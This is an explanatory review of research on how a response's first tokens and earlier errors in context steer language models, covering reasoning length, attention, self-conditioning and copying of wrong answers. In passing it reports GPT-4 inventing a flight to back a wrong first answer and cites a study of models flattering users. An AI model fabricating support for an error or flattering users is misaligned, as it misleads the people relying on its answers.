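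A model may know the correct answer and still be very unlikely to give it. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) measured the total probability models assigned to first tokens that could begin the correct answer. In one example, the answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. "Saint" had a probability of 24%, "C" 13% and "St" 12%, for a total of about 50% with rarer forms included. But the most likely single token was "Mos", at 31%, which begins a wrong answer. Greedy decoding always picks that token, while random sampling would have started correctly about half the time.

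Across nine chat models, only 2.9% to 10.2% of wrong answers began with a wrong token even though the correct answer had a probability of at least 20%. In another 12% to 37%, the correct answer also had a probability of at least 20% and the first token matched it, but a later token was wrong, as when a model wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". In the remaining 53% to 84%, the correct answer had a probability below 20%.

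Sok and colleagues could correct a much larger share of errors because they supplied the right token, however improbable it was. Their cue fixed about two-thirds of the errors in which the right token was the model's second to fifth choice, which the model might have drawn on another try. It also fixed some, but less than a third, of the errors in which the right token ranked below the top thousand. A model would almost never draw such a token by chance, so regenerating the response wouldn't help.

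It is also hard to find the right start without already knowing the answer. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B generate a continuation from each of 36 possible first characters, then kept the one with the highest confidence score. Two-thirds of the questions had a correct answer among the candidates, but the method helped little, because the model usually gave a higher score to the answer that followed its own wrong start than to the correct one.

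## How the first token keeps acting in a chain of reasoning

Unlike the refusals, apologies and answers discussed so far, the first word of a hidden chain of reasoning often has almost no meaning of its own. Yet on a math problem, a chain that begins with "Okay" can be several times as long as one that begins with "First".

The first token could affect text hundreds of tokens later in two ways. It could change the text right after it, which then shapes everything else. For example, the model might continue "Okay" with "so I need to figure out" but go straight to a calculation after "First". In that case, changing the first token afterwards would make no difference, because the later text would depend only on what came after that token. Or the model could keep using the first token directly as it writes the later ones.

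Attention, the part of a language model that brings in information from earlier tokens, makes the second route possible. At each position, many units called attention heads give every earlier token a score. The softmax formula turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and each head takes a weighted average of the information stored at those tokens. A head can give a large weight to a token 500 positions back, so the first token can directly affect any later prediction. It can also affect predictions indirectly, because the model computes the information stored at the tenth token, for example, partly from the first.

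### Words that go with long and short reasoning

In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) sorted one model's responses to 500 competition math problems (MATH-500) by length. The model was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that its developers trained it on text written by that larger reasoning model. The 100 shortest responses averaged 263 tokens and typically began with "To" or "First". The 100 longest averaged 24,389 tokens and began with "Okay" or "Alright".

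Hard problems could explain this pattern if they lead models both to start with "Okay" and to reason at length. Lin and colleagues therefore forced the reasoning to begin with "To" on every question. Averaged over four benchmarks, this shortened responses by a factor of 5.4 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 3.3 for a 32-billion-parameter one. The models kept only 60% and 68% of their original accuracy, respectively.

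Liu and colleagues forced three distilled models, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, to start their reasoning with each of the four words in turn. "Okay" and "Alright" again led to longer chains than "To" and "First" on school math, competition math, programming and logic problems. Without forcing, these four words began at least 92% of the chains on every set of problems. But those percentages are calculated across many questions, so they don't show how often the same question gets a different first word by chance.

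### Changing one token and keeping the next 199

To separate the two routes, Liu and colleagues took chains that began with "Okay" or "Alright" and kept the first 200 tokens. They changed the first token to "To" or "First", left the other 199 as they were, and had the model continue. If the first token affected the rest of the chain only through the early text, the change should have had no effect.

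The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens still to come on GSM8K, the school math problems.

| Model | First token unchanged | Changed to "To" | Changed to "First" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 1,461 | 419 | 525 |
| Qwen-7B | 1,019 | 483 | 347 |
| Llama-8B | 1,348 | 683 | 666 |

In one problem, a pet shop owner makes 50 cents on each goldfish and is 45% short of the $100 he needs for a tank. When its reasoning so far began with "Okay", Qwen-7B wrote another 659 tokens and rechecked its answer several times. With "First" in front of the same text instead, it wrote another 224. Both chains reached the right answer, 110 goldfish sold.

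The edited text begins "First, so I need to figure out", which is slightly odd. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by at most 3.1 percentage points, whereas it should have fallen sharply if the odd wording had disrupted the reasoning. The opposite change, from "To" or "First" to "Okay" or "Alright", made the rest of the reasoning longer and changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +3.3 points.

Liu and colleagues also made both changes after only 50 tokens, which allows a direct comparison of the two routes. The first token and the 49 tokens after it can each come from a long-reasoning opening ("Okay" or "Alright") or a short-reasoning one ("To" or "First"). These are the results for Llama-8B on MATH-500, averaged over the two replacement words:

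| First token | Next 49 tokens written after | Reasoning still to come | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-reasoning | Long-reasoning opening | 3,253 tokens | 81.7% |
| Short-reasoning | Long-reasoning opening | 2,244 tokens | 79.5% |
| Long-reasoning | Short-reasoning opening | 2,246 tokens | 77.9% |
| Short-reasoning | Short-reasoning opening | 337 tokens | 58.6% |

In this model, the first token influenced length about as much as the next 49 tokens combined. In Qwen-1.5B, the same calculation gives the first token about twice as much influence as the text, and in Qwen-7B it gives the first token slightly less influence than the text.

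The first token's influence faded slowly as the kept text grew. Changing a long-reasoning first token to a short-reasoning one cut Llama's remaining reasoning by 31% with 50 tokens kept and by 24% with 200.

Accuracy followed a different pattern from length. Llama kept most of its accuracy when a chain had either a long-reasoning first token or text written after one, and did badly only when it had neither. After 200 tokens, changing "To" or "First" to "Okay" still raised its accuracy from 53.4% to 66.8%, while the remaining reasoning grew from 278 to 1,992 tokens. These figures cover only the 398 problems on which a short-reasoning chain lasted at least 200 tokens. The reverse change left accuracy within a point of its original 81.4%. School math problems may need so little checking that extra length seldom helps, but many competition problems seem to benefit from it.

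The gain from 53.4% to 66.8% also shows that those chains could still recover after 199 tokens of brief reasoning. But a model can't change its first token in ordinary use, so it would have to recover in some other way.

### The positions where the first token matters

Liu and colleagues next looked for the places in a chain where the first token makes a difference. They kept the text fixed, changed only the first token, and compared the model's probabilities for the next token at every position. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

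J(t) = ½ D(p_short ‖ m) + ½ D(p_long ‖ m)

where p_short and p_long are the next-token distributions at position t after a short-reasoning and a long-reasoning first token, m is their average, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier to compare chat and base models. J is 0 if the first token makes no difference.

Suppose the model is about to write either "Wait" or "So". The probability of "Wait" is 40% if the first token was "Okay" and 5% if it was "First". The average is 22.5%, and J is about 0.097 with natural logarithms. If the probabilities were 60% and 55%, J would be about 0.001.

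Most positions were like the second case. The most sensitive 10% of positions accounted for 69% to 82% of the total divergence, depending on the model and the problems. These sensitive positions were more common near the start, but some came much later. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) describes a similar concentration in the disagreements between a base model and a reasoning model. About 8% of output tokens in a small Qwen3 model accounted for the marked disagreements.

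Attention to the first token was also higher at the sensitive positions. In the most sensitive tenth, it ranked, on average, between the 77th and 82nd percentile for that chain. This alone doesn't show that attention causes the difference in sensitivity. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of how models come to flatter or agree with users, reports that the attention head whose attention shifted most had no causal effect on that behavior.

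Liu and colleagues therefore blocked attention to the first token wherever J exceeded a threshold. They did this by setting every head's score for that token to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero. On the two sets of math problems, this closed 51% to 96% of the length gap between chains that began with "First" and those that began with "Okay". For comparison, they also blocked the first token at every third position, regardless of sensitivity. This closed less of the gap in every case, even though it affected 33% of positions and the targeted version affected at most about 23%.

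In one example, a question about the age of a boy's sister, Qwen-7B's chain took 125 tokens after "First" and 1,030 after "Okay" without blocking. With blocking at 37 positions in one chain and 20 in the other, the chains were 178 and 168 tokens long and used much the same wording. All four chains gave the right answer.

The 51% to 96% reflects both routes working together, not the second route alone. The model wrote these chains freely, so blocking an early read of the first token also kept the early text from diverging. Without the block, the model reads the first token at a sensitive position, writes a different word there, and then continues from that word.

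In another experiment, Liu and colleagues kept "First" at the start, but at sensitive positions they drew the next token from the probabilities the model would have had if the response had started with "Okay". The chains became 3.7 to 7.9 times as long, although the replacement affected fewer than 10% of positions. The reverse replacement shortened "Okay" chains by 53% to 90%. Changing a small share of later tokens can therefore produce the effect of a different first token.

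The results were weaker for programming. Changing the first token after 200 tokens shortened the remaining reasoning by only 5% to 13%. For two of the three models, blocking every third position worked better than targeting the sensitive ones. The results for logic problems were closer to those for math.

All three models learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, so they may share a tendency that other reasoning models lack. Liu and colleagues also intervened on whole sets of positions, so their results don't show which individual positions matter. None of their four words expresses an apology, a refusal or an answer. An apology may have a similarly lasting influence, but that influence could be much stronger or weaker.

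### Choosing a way to reason

The length of a response is a by-product of how the model reasons. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes linear reasoning, which goes straight through the steps, from backtracking reasoning, which returns to earlier steps to check or replace them. The distilled DeepSeek models learned from both, because DeepSeek-V3 wrote some of their training text in a linear style and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the rest with backtracking. In the paper's tests on four sets of math problems, starting with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently led to backtracking. Accuracy varied by up to 20% and length by a factor of up to 5.8, depending on the first word or phrase.

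More backtracking can help or hurt. When asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7, a distilled Llama model began with "First", made a carrying error and answered 116. When forced to begin with "Okay", it converted the numbers to base 10, checked the sum both ways and got the right answer, 146. But when a small Qwen model was asked for the capital of Greece, it answered Athens in one sentence after starting with "The", and Thessaloniki after a long discussion that started with "Okay".

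These two examples fit the overall results. On arithmetic in unusual bases, the models mostly reasoned linearly by default, and forcing them to backtrack improved performance by up to 60%. On questions about capital cities, they mostly defaulted to longer reasoning with backtracking, which hurt accuracy. Whether a first word helps can therefore depend on the question.

Nguyen and colleagues used an artificial puzzle to study why models choose badly. Each puzzle defines variables in terms of one another, such as m = n + 12 and k = m + 3, and the model must find the value of one of them, the target. Two chains of definitions lead away from the starting variable, and only one reaches the target. A model that works forward must pick a chain in its first step, before doing the work that would show which is right. Working backward from the target avoids this choice.

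Two small models were trained on 6,400 solved puzzles and then sampled many times on each new puzzle. Models trained on backward solutions quickly became almost perfect. Models trained on forward solutions became more accurate on a single try, but after a while the chance that at least one of many tries would succeed began to fall.

A simple example shows how both can happen. A model that picks the right chain half the time on every puzzle solves, on average, 50% of puzzles with one try and 75% with two. A model that always picks correctly on 60% of puzzles and always wrongly on the rest solves 60% with either one try or two. Nguyen and colleagues found that their forward models became more like the second model. They grew very confident in their first step whether it was right or wrong, and just reordering the definitions could change which chain they picked.

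Training can therefore turn a chance mistake into a consistent one. The model still commits itself in the first step, but an irrelevant feature of the prompt now determines its choice, so regenerating the response will usually give the same bad start. The problem disappeared when the training solutions began with a sentence that traced the target's dependencies and named the correct chain. As with answers that come before their explanations, the model did better when it worked out the choice before making it.

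In another experiment, half of the training solutions to school math problems were in ordinary language and half were in computer code. Models that saw each problem solved in only one style increasingly settled on one style for each new problem, while models that saw each problem solved in both kept using both, and repeated sampling remained more useful for them.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to restore the lost variety by starting each response with one of the eight most probable first tokens, chosen with equal probability. Late in training, this raised the chance of solving a school math problem at least once in many tries, compared with ordinary sampling. They argue that the benefit comes from changing the initial choice and not just from extra randomness. Results from early in training support this. With eight tries, one small Qwen model solved 73% of problems with varied first tokens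 and 62% at a temperature of 1.3. By the last checkpoint, the figures were 73% and 72%, so a higher temperature did almost as well.

### Learned association

"Okay" leads to longer reasoning even though it isn't an instruction to reason at length. Liu and colleagues suggest this happens because models learn which expressions tend to occur with which kinds of text. If chains that begin with "Okay" are usually long in the training data, a model that has written "Okay" will tend to write a long chain too.

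*Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on a formal version of this idea, in which each document is the product of a hidden task or intent that the model has to infer from the text so far. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) likewise describes a model's responses as a mixture of hidden strategies. On algorithmic tasks, it recovered strategies that could be transferred from one problem to another.

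On this view, "Okay" is strong evidence of a long chain of reasoning if few short chains begin with it. Similarly, an apology is strong evidence of a refusal if few helpful answers begin with one.

But ideal inference of this kind would not explain why changing the first token still matters 200 tokens later. In an invented example, each of the next 199 tokens is 5% more likely in a long chain than in a short one, so together they favor a long chain by about 16,000 to 1. If "First" is 30 times as common at the start of short chains as at the start of long ones, putting it at the front still leaves odds of more than 500 to 1 in favor of a long chain. An ideal reader would hardly change its prediction, yet Qwen-1.5B cut its remaining reasoning by about two-thirds. This suggests that the model gives the first token more weight than the rest of the text justifies.

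Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Think*, reach a similar conclusion and describe the effect as a form of overfitting, meaning that the model has learned an accidental feature of its training data too well. They studied Qwen3-8B, a model with a thinking mode that special markers at the start of the response normally turn on or off. In thinking mode, the chain usually begins with "Okay".

| Start of the response | MATH-500 | AIME (harder competition math) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
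|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 83.2% | 21.3% | 37.5% |
| Thinking off, then "Okay" | 92.3% | 55.3% | 47.3% |
| "Okay" without the marker that opens the reasoning | 94.1% | 72.7% | 59.3% |
| Thinking on | 94.6% | 71.6% | 60.9% |

"Okay" recovered much of the benefit of thinking even when the markers were meant to turn thinking off. When the marker that opens the reasoning was missing, "Okay" recovered nearly all of the benefit. Later tokens also attended more to "Okay" than to any other token in the opening.

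If the effect comes from training, a model with different training should respond to a different word. Yang and colleagues tested this with DASD-4B-Thinking, whose chains begin with "We need". In that model, the token "We" received the most attention. They then used "We" as the word that starts reasoning in a mixed format that also includes the signal for no thinking. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 88.8%, compared with 82.4% with thinking off and 90.8% with it on.

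The same format was also used to test a mismatched word. In Qwen3-8B, "Okay" led to 92.3% accuracy and an average of 2,753 tokens. "We" led to 82.2% and 1,104 tokens, about the same as with thinking off. Because the two versions differed only in that word, this is good evidence that the effect depends on what a model has learned to write after it. The evidence would be stronger if "Okay" failed in DASD-4B-Thinking, since "Okay" might also suggest informal, exploratory writing in any model that has read a lot of ordinary text.

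Lin and colleagues compared internal activations at the start of fast and slow chains and extracted the direction in which they differed most. Pushing the activations toward fast reasoning at every token shortened responses, while pushing them toward slow reasoning lengthened responses and raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points on average. The model therefore has an internal state that corresponds to its way of reasoning, and "Okay" may help to set it. But the experiment pushed the activations at every token, so it doesn't show that a single word sets the state for the whole chain.

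Tokens at several later points in a chain can also change its direction. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) divided the chains of two distilled DeepSeek models into steps and found that the first token of each step corresponded closely to the kind of thinking that followed. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled the chains of a larger distilled model from the start of each sentence. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step changed the final answer more than sentences that carried out calculations. Certain attention heads also repeatedly attended to these planning and doubting sentences, although the attention a sentence received was only weakly correlated with its measured effect (0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

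Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that language models learn to simulate many characters from their training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. An unprompted apology might then make the model more likely to continue as a character who makes mistakes. They did not test this extension of their idea with first tokens.

If learned association is the right explanation, an apology could even improve a model's answer when careful corrections usually follow "I apologize" in its training text.

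## Self-conditioning: how early errors raise the rate of later ones

A model that gets 99% of steps right will usually make at least one error in a task of 100 steps, even if no error affects the steps after it. Self-conditioning adds to this compounding, because an error in the context makes later errors more likely. Both effects make long tasks more likely to fail, but only self-conditioning would let a bad start lower the accuracy of later steps.

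### Compounding at a constant error rate

If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing t steps without an error is pᵗ. The horizon is the number of steps at which this chance falls to some chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, the horizon is 0.693 / 0.01005, or 69 steps. Raising p to 0.999 extends it to 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

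The formula assumes that the error rate stays the same throughout the task, whatever has happened before, and that the model never corrects an error. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar argument about tokens in 2023. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a response of 100 tokens has only a 37% chance of being fully correct, and that chance falls quickly as responses get longer.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes both assumptions. It argues that models routinely correct themselves partway through a response and that errors are concentrated in a small number of key tokens. If a response of 1,000 tokens had 50 key tokens with a 1% error rate and no errors elsewhere, it would be correct 60.5% of the time. With a 1% error rate on all 1,000 tokens, it would be correct 0.004% of the time.

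### A 100-step example

Suppose one model has a constant error rate of 1%, while another has an error rate of 1% until its first error and 5% from then on. If the second model gets step 1 wrong, it can expect this many errors in 100 steps:

1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95

If it gets step 1 right, it has a 63.0% chance of making a first error somewhere in the other 99 steps. On average, 36.0 steps come after that first error (counting zero for runs without one), so the expected number of errors is

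0.630 + 36.0 × 0.05 = 2.43

| Error rate | Expected errors if step 1 is wrong | Expected errors if step 1 is right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 1.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1%, then 5% after the first error | 5.95 | 2.43 | 3.52 |

If the error rate is constant, a wrong first step adds just one error to the total. With self-conditioning, it also causes about 2.5 later errors. But only one run in a hundred starts with an error, and most of the harm comes from first errors at later steps, so preventing all errors at step 1 would reduce the average number of errors per run only from 2.46 to 2.43.

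The error rate at each step is a better measure of self-conditioning than the share of perfect runs, which self-conditioning can't change. Both models behave identically until the first error, so each completes all 100 steps without an error 36.6% of the time. But the second model's error rate, averaged over many runs, rises from 1% at step 1 to 3.5% at step 100.

A rising error rate could also come from the growing length of the text, and errors may cluster in certain runs because those runs had harder material. Experimenters can rule out these explanations by writing errors into the context, just as they can force a response's opening.

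### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge, and even small models can perform a single step of it. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user sends one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

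They scored each turn relative to the model's own previous total. Suppose the model wrongly replies 60 after "coach", and the next word, "doubt", has a value of −64. A reply of −4 then counts as correct. Without this rule, a single mistake could cause every later total to be marked wrong, even if the model never made another.

The main tests used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to reply without writing out intermediate steps. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns more than half the time. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant error rate. The trends were much the same at temperature 0, so they don't depend on unlucky sampling.

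To separate the effect of errors from the effect of length, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them were wrong. A history with no errors shows the effect of length alone, which can reduce accuracy even when the extra text is only blank space, according to research cited in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026).

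At turn 100, accuracy was lower than at the start of the conversation, even after an error-free history. It fell further as the share of wrong replies in the history rose. The researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so harder material can't explain this second drop.

Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but they were no less affected by earlier errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. Their accuracy fell as errors were added to that history, and Sinha and colleagues conclude that self-conditioning increases with size. They attribute this to larger models being better at continuing whatever pattern the context contains, which helps when the examples are correct but hurts when they are wrong. Some of the increase may arise because a model that starts near 100%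 has more accuracy to lose.

By contrast, when Qwen3 models reasoned before each reply, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the error rate in the history, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Training with rewards for correct answers may have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern. Or the models may have worked on each turn more independently because the software removes their old reasoning from the conversation. The models' reasoning didn't refer to the earlier totals, which suggests that they added up the words again from the beginning.

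Asking an ordinary model to think step by step didn't have the same benefit. Gemma 3 models still did worse after a history with errors. The conversation also had to include their earlier working, because otherwise they copied the format of the bare answers and stopped writing out their working.

The researchers also tried some remedies. Telling the model to recheck its previous total at every turn helped Gemma at first, but the extra text soon filled its context. Keeping only the most recent turns worked better. That suits a task where the latest total contains everything the model needs, but in many conversations the older turns contain information that appears nowhere else.

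The running sum is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of AI agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are subjective and cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often an early error leads to failure.

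### Keeping or removing the model's own replies

Artificial errors may affect a model differently than its own errors do. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) therefore compared conversations that kept the model's real replies with versions that contained only the user's messages. In one experiment, the user revealed each of 48 school math problems piece by piece over four to nine turns.

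| Model | Solved, own replies kept | Solved, own replies removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.8% | 89.6% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.3% | 35.4% |

The difference for Llama-4 Scout could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. At the last turn, Mistral often still requested more information when it already had everything it needed. It was more likely to answer when its earlier requests were removed from the context. A pattern of unhelpful replies can therefore persist across turns even when the replies contain no factual errors.

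Şenol also built conversations of 100 turns in which models tracked quantities such as budgets and stock. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, although the questions did not get harder. Replacing the history with a verified summary of the current state kept accuracy 52 to 59 percentage points higher.

This second result can't measure self-conditioning, because the summary shortens the text, removes the model's mistakes and supplies the correct state all at once. Unlike Sinha and colleagues, Şenol also scored answers against the true state, so one wrong quantity could make many later answers wrong without the model making any new mistakes.

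Removing errors from the record can do harm when the errors have had effects outside the conversation. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had entered a wrong value in a plan, such as the wrong venue for one day of the week. They paused each task at that point, edited the agent's history and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They then measured how many of the next few entries the new model got right.

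A note that identified the error and gave the correct value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% after an uninformative note of the same length. But when the researchers rewrote the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value originally, the share fell from 50% to 44%. This edit corrected the value in the history but left the wrong one in the plan. Unlike this task, the running-sum task has nothing outside the conversation to fix.

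The note and the rewritten history also differed in position and apparent author, so Pakhomov and colleagues can't attribute the whole gap to honesty about the error. Still, their results suggest that an error in the context can help the model when it has to repair the error's effects.

### Wrong answers to the same question

A model can copy a wrong attempt at the same problem, whereas the earlier totals in the running-sum task are not possible answers to the next question. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks in math, science, code and puzzles. They gave each model a problem and one or two wrong solutions, told it to check them, and asked for a new solution. The wrong solutions came from a few strong open models, so in most cases the errors were not the tested model's own.

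Accuracy typically fell by 10% to 20%, though some models lost much more. These are the results on 21 problems from a 2025 math competition, HMMT, with 16 responses per problem:

| Model | No wrong solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
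| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 41.4% |

The strongest models were the least affected. With one wrong solution, GPT-5 gave 21 fewer correct responses out of 336, a drop that a change on two or three problems could produce. GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, lost nearly two-thirds of its accuracy.

Cheng and colleagues chose problems that the strong open models solved only some of the time, so a wrong solution could more easily change the outcome. The drops would probably be smaller on a random selection that included many easy problems.

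To test whether models were imitating the wrong solutions, the researchers used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. They represented each attempt as a tree of operations and measured the difference between two attempts by the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Attempts made after a wrong solution were closer to it than attempts made without one, so the models were reusing parts of its structure, not just making more mistakes.

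Telling the model that the solution was wrong didn't eliminate the effect, and the model's own recognition of the error didn't always help. Cheng and colleagues looked at only the responses that correctly judged the solution wrong before trying again. In these, the Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than with no wrong solution, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse. Selecting only responses with a correct verdict should favor the models, so the remaining drop is more convincing.

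In the closest test of a model's own errors, GPT-OSS-20B revised its answers repeatedly, with each attempt placed in the context for the next, and its accuracy gradually declined. When the model instead made separate attempts and the researchers took the most common answer, accuracy rose with the number of attempts.

Cheng and colleagues then trained this model to start again from scratch whenever it judged a solution to be wrong. On ten competition problems from 2024, its accuracy after one wrong solution rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it reached without one. On 13 problems from 2025, the gain was only 2 percentage points. The training also made the model worse at using correct solutions.

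### Repeating the same wrong answer

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the same wrong answer appears several times. They wrote conversations in which the user asked a question, the assistant gave a wrong answer, and the exchange repeated up to ten times before the model had to answer for itself. The user never objected, whereas the user in the frustration experiments kept rejecting Gemma's answers. The whole study covered ten models and ten tasks.

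Such earlier mistakes reduced the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37% on questions about geometric shapes. The drop occurred even though Gemini was allowed up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. In three small open models, one earlier mistake lowered accuracy by 10% to 42%, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%.

Much of the damage came from models copying the inserted wrong answer. Four-choice science questions have three wrong answers, so if a model chose among them at random, about a third of its errors would match the inserted one. In seven open models, the actual share was 45% to 87% after two repetitions and 75% to 99% after ten. The researchers picked the inserted answers at random, so these weren't simply mistakes the models were already inclined to make.

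Nam and colleagues expected models to be most vulnerable on questions they found difficult, but a model's initial accuracy on a question was only weakly related to its accuracy after the inserted mistakes. Training on conversations with inserted errors made models much more resistant to such errors, but it didn't reliably help models correct their own wrong answers over several turns. To recover from an inserted error, a model may only need to give the answer it would have given anyway, whereas it may not know how to solve a problem it got wrong on its own.

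### Whether the findings on reasoning models conflict

Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning prevented self-conditioning, whereas reasoning models did worse in the other two studies. A difference between model families is unlikely to explain this, because Cheng and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models. On a set of graduate-level science questions, one wrong solution cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 57.6% to 34.2%. The tasks differ in ways that offer a better explanation:

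| Study | Error in the context | What the model does next | Were reasoning models affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Wrong totals from earlier turns | Adds another number | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Wrong solution to the same problem | Checks it and solves the problem | Yes, some severely |
| Nam and colleagues | Wrong answer to the same question | Answers the question again | Yes |

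A reasoning model can ignore the earlier totals and redo the sum from the list of words, a long but easy task. The competition problems are much harder to solve from scratch, and the wrong solution offers a plausible way to start. Cheng and colleagues also told the models to check the solution, so the models couldn't ignore it.

The results are therefore compatible, but they don't show that reasoning fixes self-conditioning in general. Reasoning seems to help most when the model can easily work out the answer without using its earlier output. The studies also measure somewhat different things. Self-conditioning, strictly defined, is an effect of the model's own errors, but most of the wrong solutions in *Contextual Drag* came from other models.

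### One answer shifts another

An earlier answer can also influence the answer to a different question, where the model can't just repeat a solution. Armstrong (2026) tested this in *Written Once, Read Differently* with 22 open models of 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. He wrote six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 subjects, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" He set the model's answer to one question to "Yes" or "No", then measured how this affected its answer to another question about the same subject.

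His measure, the coupling, is a difference in log-odds:

κ = log-odds of "yes" after a forced "Yes" − log-odds of "yes" after a forced "No"

The two conversations differ by one token, so any difference in the second answer comes from that token. A coupling of 2 would raise the probability of "yes" from 50% to 88%, but only from 99% to 99.9%, so the same coupling can change an uncertain answer much more than a confident one. The forced answer changed the probability of "yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by an average of 71 points in the other, Qwen3-0.6B.

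A forced "Yes" often made a "yes" to the second question less likely, and in 15 of the 22 models it did so for more than half of the question pairs. Sometimes this is consistent, since someone who calls chess a sport may be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby. But consistency can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also depended on the prompt. In one Qwen3 model, a forced "Yes" made another "yes" more likely in 12% of pairs when the prompt asked it to answer as a survey respondent, and in 81% when the prompt described a helpful assistant.

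Armstrong also found that the forced answer shifts the model's internal activations in a similar direction across topics. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, so the answer leaves a measurable trace that later computations use in different ways. An earlier answer can therefore strongly influence later ones without locking the model into repeating it.

Many of the questions were matters of opinion, so the experiment doesn't show whether a wrong answer leads to more wrong answers. Armstrong also turned off reasoning in the Qwen3 models, so we don't know whether reasoning would have reduced the coupling.

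### From turns to tokens within a response

An error can also affect later text within a single response, because the unfinished response is part of the context just as earlier turns are. Snowballing, in which GPT-4 invented a flight to support a wrong first answer, is an example. (Exposure bias, the mismatch between training on human text and generating from the model's own, is a related problem at the level of tokens.)

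The error rates from the running-sum task don't carry over so easily to a packing list, because each turn of the task has one correct answer, while most tokens in a packing list could be replaced without making the list wrong. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats an error as final only when the model has committed to a meaning from which it can't get back to the intended one. An opening "I'm sorry" doesn't commit the model in that way, because a good packing list can still follow.

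A single opening also exposes the model to fewer errors than a history full of mistakes. The clearest results from Sinha and colleagues concern turn 100, after the model has read 99 earlier replies, many of them wrong. Nam and colleagues found large effects from one mistake, but that mistake was a complete wrong answer to the question the model had to answer next. An opening that states a wrong answer is closer to that case than an opening that apologizes.

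Reasoning models may be less protected from their own earlier errors within a response than between turns. Software can delete old reasoning before the next turn, but a mistake in the current reasoning stays in the context while the model finishes reasoning. However, the model can still correct the mistake before it answers.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested this by introducing an error into one step of chains of reasoning that had originally led to correct answers, then having the model continue from there. According to a judge model, the error led to a wrong answer in 27.8% of cases. The tested model explicitly corrected the error in 26.9% and reached the right answer without mentioning it in the remaining 45.3%. Simpler scoring rules put the share of wrong answers at 43.0%, so the exact figure is uncertain, but by either count most of the errors did not lead to a wrong answer.

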